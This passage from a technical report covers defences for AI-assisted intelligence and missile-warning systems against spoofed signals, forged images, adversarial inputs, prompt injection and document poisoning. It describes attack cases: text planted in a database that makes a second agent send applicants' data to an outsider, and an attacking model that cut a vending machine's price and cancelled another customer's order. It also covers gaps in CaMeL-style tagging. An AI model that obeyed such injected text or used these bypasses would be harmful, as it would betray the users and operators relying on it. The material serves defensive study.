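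The last remedy is for someone other than the author to compare the report with the raw sources before it goes out. Neither directive clearly requires this. ICD 203 makes agencies run a programme to evaluate samples of their reports. This can reveal bad habits, but the evaluators may not look at a particular report until after someone has acted on it. ICD 206 applies only to the types of report that agencies list. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, an agency can even issue a report without its sources if it issues a full version within 30 days, but the boarding of the Chinese ship would have been over long before then.

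People want to skip review because it takes time. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes analysts who receive machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for others to validate the sources or approve the report. At two minutes a claim, a 40-claim report takes 80 minutes to check, but the reviewer can start with the claims that someone intends to act on. The planned boarding depended on one claim about the cargo, which someone with the right expertise might have checked against the manifest in a few minutes.

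### Which measures would catch the manifest errors

The table lists the expected results of applying three of the automatic measures to the errors in the *Marit Holm* summary. No one has run this test, so these expectations are based on how each method works.

| Error in the summary | Citation check | Ten repeated runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented guidance unit | Yes | Probably | Perhaps |
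| "Rocket-motor casings" on the manifest | Probably | Only if the answers vary | Unlikely |
| "Possibly" dropped from the clerk's message | If the checker compares certainty | Only if some runs keep the word | Unlikely |
| Lorries "collected" the cargo | If the link is checked as a claim | Perhaps | Unlikely |
| "Yes" to the analyst's leading question | Yes, if the answer must cite a passage | Unlikely | Unlikely |
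| An out-of-date owner from training data | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| No mention of the brewery supplier | No | Perhaps | No |

The citation check does best because most of these are source errors and the documents are available. It would reject the out-of-date owner without establishing who owns the ship now, because none of the documents names an owner. It would help much less if an analyst supplied no documents and asked who owned the ship in 2019. Repeated runs and probes are more useful in that case because they test for signs of guessing and need no source.

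Repeated runs work badly on the leading question because every run starts from the same words. Asking a second time in neutral terms, such as "What does the manifest list?", would be a better test than asking the leading question ten more times. If the answer to the neutral question is "steel cylinders", the software can show the analyst both answers.

Catching the missing brewery supplier requires starting from the documents and checking what the summary left out. A language model could do this, but it would have to recognise that the address matters, which is a harder judgement than finding that a guidance unit in the summary isn't in the documents. Repeated runs might help if some of the other summaries happen to mention the brewery. A human reviewer who reads only the passages that the summary cites could also miss the supplier, so the reviewer needs to read the whole manifest.

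None of these measures would detect a forged post about the lorries if the summary reported it accurately, nor would a reviewer who compared the summary with the documents.

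## Engineering measures against spoofing

To keep out forged material, engineers have to protect the sources themselves. The right protection depends on how the false material reaches the model.

### Authenticating and checking signals

Engineers can make a signal harder to forge by adding a code that only the real transmitter can produce. Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, has offered this to civilian users since July 2025. Each satellite computes a code from its navigation message and a secret key, broadcasts the message and the code, and releases the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver then uses the key to recompute the code and checks that it matches the one it received. To produce a matching code, a forger would have needed the key before its release.

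Authentication protects the content of a navigation message, but a receiver also uses the signals' arrival times to work out its position, so an adversary who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay can still shift that position. Authenticated navigation also can't expose a dishonest crew or an invented ship such as the *Khat Shekan*, because it does not authenticate the ships' own AIS broadcasts.

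Engineers can protect sensor data in a similar way. The sensor or its ground station uses a secret key to attach a code to each message, and the command post rejects any message whose code doesn't match. Such a check might have kept the 1979 test scenario off NORAD's screens, if the test equipment did not have the sensors' keys. The check would not expose a decoy, because a sensor that detected one would send a message with a valid code.

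Consistency checks look at whether the reported data are physically possible. Suppose the *Marit Holm*, a freighter with a top speed of 14 knots, reports a position of 25°30′N, 55°00′E at 14:00 and 25°42′N, 55°10′E at 14:06. A minute of latitude is one nautical mile, and a minute of longitude is shorter by the cosine of the latitude. The distance and speed are therefore

$$d = \sqrt{12^2 + (10 \cos 25.6^\circ)^2} \approx 15 \text{ nautical miles}, \qquad v = \frac{15}{0.1} = 150 \text{ knots}$$

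At least one of the reports must be wrong, but the calculation doesn't show which one, or whether anyone lied. Two ships may be using the same identity number by mistake. If the reported positions of a hundred ships jump to the same spot at once, regional interference is a more likely cause than deliberate falsification by every crew.

An adversary can avoid this check by introducing the error slowly. If a false signal makes the ship's apparent position drift from its real one at 2 knots, and the ship reports every 10 seconds, each report is only about 10 metres further off than the last, which is about the size of ordinary navigation error. After ten hours the reported position is 20 nautical miles from the real one, but the reports never show an impossible speed. A satellite radar image or a coastal radar would reveal the difference.

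Physics can also help check missile tracks, because an object coasting through space follows a path set by gravity. However, a light balloon follows the same path as a warhead until both meet the atmosphere. A rule that rejects sharp turns at lower altitudes could reject a real weapon that manoeuvres.

Speed checks and comparisons between sensors need only ordinary software, and operators can use them now. The software should run before the language model and attach its result to the record. A model that receives "position reported by AIS, fails speed check" may then report that the position is doubtful.

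### Signed pictures and detectors of synthetic images

C2PA is a standard for recording where a picture, video or document came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, maintains it. A camera or editing program computes a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes. It then uses a private key to sign the hash together with statements about the device, the time and any edits. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is valid and the file has not changed since it was signed.

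A valid signature proves where a file came from and that it hasn't been altered since signing, but not that what it shows is true. A signed photograph of lorries leaving the garrison at Velda could show the weekly laundry run rather than a deployment, and a camera will sign a photograph of a fake displayed on a good screen. A state can also sign its own forgeries, so a Russian state agency's signature on a satellite picture would prove only that the agency had issued it.

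Proof of origin also depends on the security of the device. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got a Z6III camera to sign an image it had not taken.

Many pictures will have no signature, because most devices don't add one and many websites remove the record when a user uploads a file. An analyst therefore can't assume an unsigned picture is fake. The standard is most useful where a service can require it, for example when buying images from a commercial satellite company.

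Detectors are designed to recognise synthetic images by the traces that generators leave in them. They can be very accurate on images from a generator included in their training data but much less accurate on images from others. In the 2023 GenImage benchmark, a standard network trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 classified 99.9 per cent of images correctly when the fakes came from that generator. When the fakes came from Midjourney, its accuracy fell to about 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

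The problem persisted in Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people had circulated, published by Chandra and colleagues in 2025. Open-source image detectors scored 45 per cent lower on it than on earlier benchmarks, measured by AUC, as for the hallucination detectors above. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts. A forger can also try several generators and post only an image that a public detector classifies as real.

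A detector's result is best treated as one piece of evidence. For example, a hypothetical detector might flag 80 per cent of fakes and 10 per cent of genuine pictures. If it doesn't flag a picture, the odds that the picture is genuine rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A picture that was equally likely to be genuine or fake would then be 82 per cent likely to be genuine, which is too uncertain to support a missile warning. Detectors that work reliably on unfamiliar generators are still a research goal.

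### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for altered inputs by including them in training. For each training image $x$ with the correct label $y$, a program searches for the small change $\delta$ that causes the largest error $L$. Engineers then adjust the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

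Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the program may make. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported one of the best results, on small photographs in ten categories. Their classifier labelled about 94 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and 74 per cent when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary classifier gets almost everything wrong under such attacks. Engineers can use adversarial training now, but it does not guarantee protection and may not work against kinds of change that the training left out.

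Certified robustness does give a guarantee. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, software adds random noise to an image many times and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the leading label has a probability of at least $p$, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$.

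That is small for an infrared image of 224 by 224 pixels with brightness running from 0 to 1. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. If an attacker alters every pixel equally, the certificate covers a change of about 0.005 per pixel, or 1.3 steps out of 255. Turning two pixels from black to white gives a change of size $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, which the certificate does not cover. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign altered far more than two pixels.

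The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same. If the classifier has mistaken a gas flare for a missile, the certificate may cover that mistake. Computing a certificate is also slow. Cohen and colleagues ran the classifier 100,000 times per image. Researchers have designed other certificates for stickers and patches, but none covers every way an adversary could repaint a launcher or heat a decoy, and certified robustness for this purpose is still at the research stage.

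### How often prompt injection still works

Developers train models to ignore instructions in the documents they read. OpenAI built an attacking model for this purpose, and its *GPT-Red* (2026) presents the model as a way to find weaknesses faster than human testers can. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI rewards the attacker when it makes another model fail, and rewards the defending models when they resist and still finish their task.

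In recent system cards, the reports that describe a model's safety tests, developers state how often attacks still succeed. Both companies in the table used tests from Gray Swan, a security firm, in which an attacker uses text in a web page, file or email to try to make the model do something harmful. The figures are the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | 1,810 attacks (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)) |
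|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the tests used different sets of attacks and had different safeguards switched on. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both columns and does worse on the larger set. In each column, a newer model does much better than an older one, but no model reaches zero.

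Success rates also depend on the attacker. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user's own message contains the attack. Single attempts from Gray Swan's set of 1,130 attacks succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. Those attacks came through documents, which may explain part of the difference. But OpenAI had also trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, so the lower figure partly measures how well the model had learned to resist GPT-Red in particular.

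Published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, and Anthropic warns that tests with a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The company therefore also let an attacking program practise on its test scenarios. In coding tasks, only 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, but the program had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 of them. A detector that inspects incoming material reduced that number to four. In web browsing tests with Anthropic's strongest safeguards and ten attempts per scenario, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

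A model's resistance to attack depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempted attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, attackers had a 57.1 per cent chance of success by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

An intelligence service should be careful about applying any of these figures to summaries, because Gray Swan's tests count harmful actions such as stealing or destroying data. A summary that omitted one line of a shipping manifest would not count as a successful attack, even though that omission might be all an adversary wanted.

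The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that training will ever remove language models' vulnerability to prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, its technical director for platforms research, compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form makes a database run a command. Programmers can stop that attack completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token, so he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fix prompt injection in the same way.

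He recommends reducing the likelihood and the damage instead, mainly with ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. Nuclear warning seems likely to be one of those systems, at least for any model whose output could trigger an action.

Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that if protection for databases worked only 99 per cent of the time, nothing that relies on them would be safe, because attackers can keep trying until they find the remaining 1 per cent. He therefore rejects the common argument that imperfect protection is acceptable because no security measure is perfect.

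### Separating instructions from data

Willison also proposed a design in which one model plans and another reads. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on that idea. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of posts about Pier 4, to go to the duty officer. The planning model sees only this request and writes a short program:

1. Fetch the posts that mention Pier 4.
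2. Have the reading model summarise them.
3. Send the summary to the duty officer.

Ordinary software runs the program. The reading model sees the posts but can't use tools. If a post contains an instruction to send the analyst's files elsewhere, the reading model can't send them, and the program has no step for doing so because the planning model wrote it without seeing the posts.

An attacker might still alter the data used in a legitimate step. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the tags before each action. For example, a rule could block any message whose recipient's address came from a post.

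Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that injected text can still change the value the reading model returns. The duty officer's summary could therefore leave out the lorries, or repeat a forged claim about them. CaMeL prevents a document from taking over the system's actions, but it can't make the summary accurate.

The separation reduces the number of tasks completed. On AgentDojo, a set of office tasks for testing prompt injection, Debenedetti and colleagues reported a completion rate of 77 per cent with CaMeL and 84 per cent without any defence. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a larger drop on 112 industrial tasks that several agents had to complete together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

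Those losses came from the separation alone, because Peters-Gill and colleagues had not enabled any rules about tags. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that enabling CaMeL's rules halved the number of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's banking tests.

One reason for the loss is that the planning model has to write the whole program before anything has been read, so it has to predict what form each tool's results will take. This suits routine work such as forwarding a summary, but analysts often can't choose their next question until they have read the answer to the last one.

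The protection also weakens when agents work together, as the Pentagon intends them to in its Agent Network project. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, to summarise job applications and send the summary to a colleague. One agent put text from a database into its request to another, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Text planted in the database then made the second agent send the applicants' data to an outsider.

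They fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. In their own benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own protection, and never with the separate channels. The extra protection reduced the share of industrial tasks completed by only 3.2 percentage points. But no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, which suggests that the attacks were not very strong.

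Mistakes in the tagging can leave other gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that skips a step only when a secret number is high. CaMeL tags values changed by the steps that run, so a value the skipped step would have changed stays untagged, even though it can reveal that the number is high. They built an alternative and proved mathematically that its tagging has no such gap. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's rules turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

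Nikolaou and colleagues, some of whom work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, check a language model's plan before any of it runs. Their software maps every order in which the plan's steps could occur and tests these sequences against rules such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If a sequence breaks a rule, the model receives that sequence and tries again. A warning centre could use such a rule to require plans to query a second sensor before any alert. The software can confirm that a plan includes this query, but it cannot confirm that the sensor's answer will be true.

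These systems are still research prototypes, but developers can already use the simplest part of the idea by giving no tools to a model that reads outside material.

### Keeping planted documents out

The most direct way to protect a document store is to control who can add to it. The service can keep a list of approved sources, hold new open-source material in a separate area until someone has vetted it, and record who added each document and when. These controls need no new technology and would stop an outsider from planting texts like those in PoisonedRAG, unless the texts arrived through an approved source.

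Vetting can hinder early warning, because the first report of an attack may come from an account that nobody has seen before. A service can let the model read unvetted material if every claim drawn from that material keeps the label "unvetted".

The store should also record which documents contributed to each summary. If someone later exposes the post about lorries at Velda as a forgery, software can list every saved summary that used it.

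A model may also treat a claim as well supported because it reads it in several passages. Weighting by independent origin addresses this by counting sources instead of passages. Suppose a search returns eight passages about Velda. Six, from websites run by one propaganda network, say that the missile regiment has left, and two, from unrelated local newspapers, say that it hasn't. Counting passages gives six to two for departure, while counting origins gives two to one against it.

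It is hard to tell which sources are independent. Software can detect copied text and shared website registrations, but a network can use a language model to reword each article and can hide who owns the sites. The weighting also fails in a data void, where the planted page is the only source, though the software can still flag that the claim has a single origin.

Researchers have also changed how a model reads search results. In 2024 Xiang and colleagues had a model answer from each passage separately and then combined the answers, so that a planted passage could not affect how the model read the others. They could prove a minimum level of accuracy as long as only a few of the passages were planted. If all of them are planted, as they could be in the PoisonedRAG attack, combining the answers doesn't help.

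A service has less control over a commercial model's training data. It can vet any text it uses to train the model further, and keep to a fixed version so that earlier test results stay relevant. No one has a reliable way to inspect a finished model and show that it has no backdoor.

### Which measures are ready

| Route | Usable now | Still research |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Galileo's authentication, codes on sensor data, checks of speed and against other sensors | Proof of identity for ships' AIS broadcasts |
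| Posts and images | C2PA where suppliers use it, detectors as weak evidence | Detectors that work on unfamiliar generators |
| Adversarial inputs | Adversarial training, with some loss of accuracy | Certificates that cover real objects and decoys |
| Prompt injection | Models trained to resist it, no tools for models that read outside material | CaMeL and its successors |
| Poisoning | Controlled stores, records of origin, labels on unvetted material | Reliable grouping by origin, detection of backdoors |

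None of the measures in the middle column would reliably catch a plausible forged post with a genuine photograph. Designers therefore have to assume that some false input will reach the model, and limit the effects of that input.

### Limiting the model's role

David C recommends that a model processing material from someone should have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and another programmer. A model that reads public posts should therefore be able to do no more in a warning centre than a stranger on the internet could. It might add a note to an officer's queue, but it should not raise the alert level or edit a target database.

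Even harmless-looking actions need this limit. If a model that reads posts can turn a sensor towards an object, an adversary can use false posts to turn the sensor away from a real launch.

If a model reads public posts and secret intercepts in the same session, an instruction planted in a post could affect how it interprets the intercepts. An intelligence service could process each kind of source in a separate session and label the results before anyone combines them. This makes some connections between sources harder to find, and finding connections is the main reason for using the model.

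For missile warning, the safest place for a language model is outside the direct path from sensor to officer. Sensor data would still go through the tracking software to the officer's screen, and the model would receive a copy over a physically one-way link. The model could search launch notices and intelligence reports and show what it found beside the track. If an adversary misled the model, the track would remain unchanged on the screen, and officers could still expose false alarms by comparing independent sensors, as they have in the past.

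These restrictions are available now, but a misleading note can still sway an officer who reads it before looking at the track. The display could hide the note until the officer has recorded a first judgement, though this would add a few seconds.

David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, its outputs and its attempts to use tools. Attackers usually have to refine their methods, so a series of failed attempts may be the earliest sign of an attack.

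### Adversarial testing before use

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs attack a system before its real opponents do. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office, then attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. The Pentagon uses commercial models, so an adversary can often buy access to a similar model and practise in the same way. Testers should therefore assume that attackers have already practised.

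A large number of failed attacks can be misleading. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same one many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. OpenAI's models became more resistant with such training, perhaps because GPT-Red kept finding more varied attacks.

If a system resists 1,000 independent attacks, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of such attacks would succeed. If the 1,000 are variants of only 20 attacks, the limit rises to about 14 per cent. Both limits apply only to the kinds of attack that the testers thought of.

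The Federation of American Scientists wants stricter oversight for AI in early warning and decision support than for lower-risk nuclear work such as modelling how warheads age. It proposes testing the operators as well as the software under realistic conditions, including when people are tired, distracted or under pressure. For the system described here, testers could plant a forged post about Velda during a night exercise while showing a harmless radar track, and record whether the officers check the post before they report an attack.
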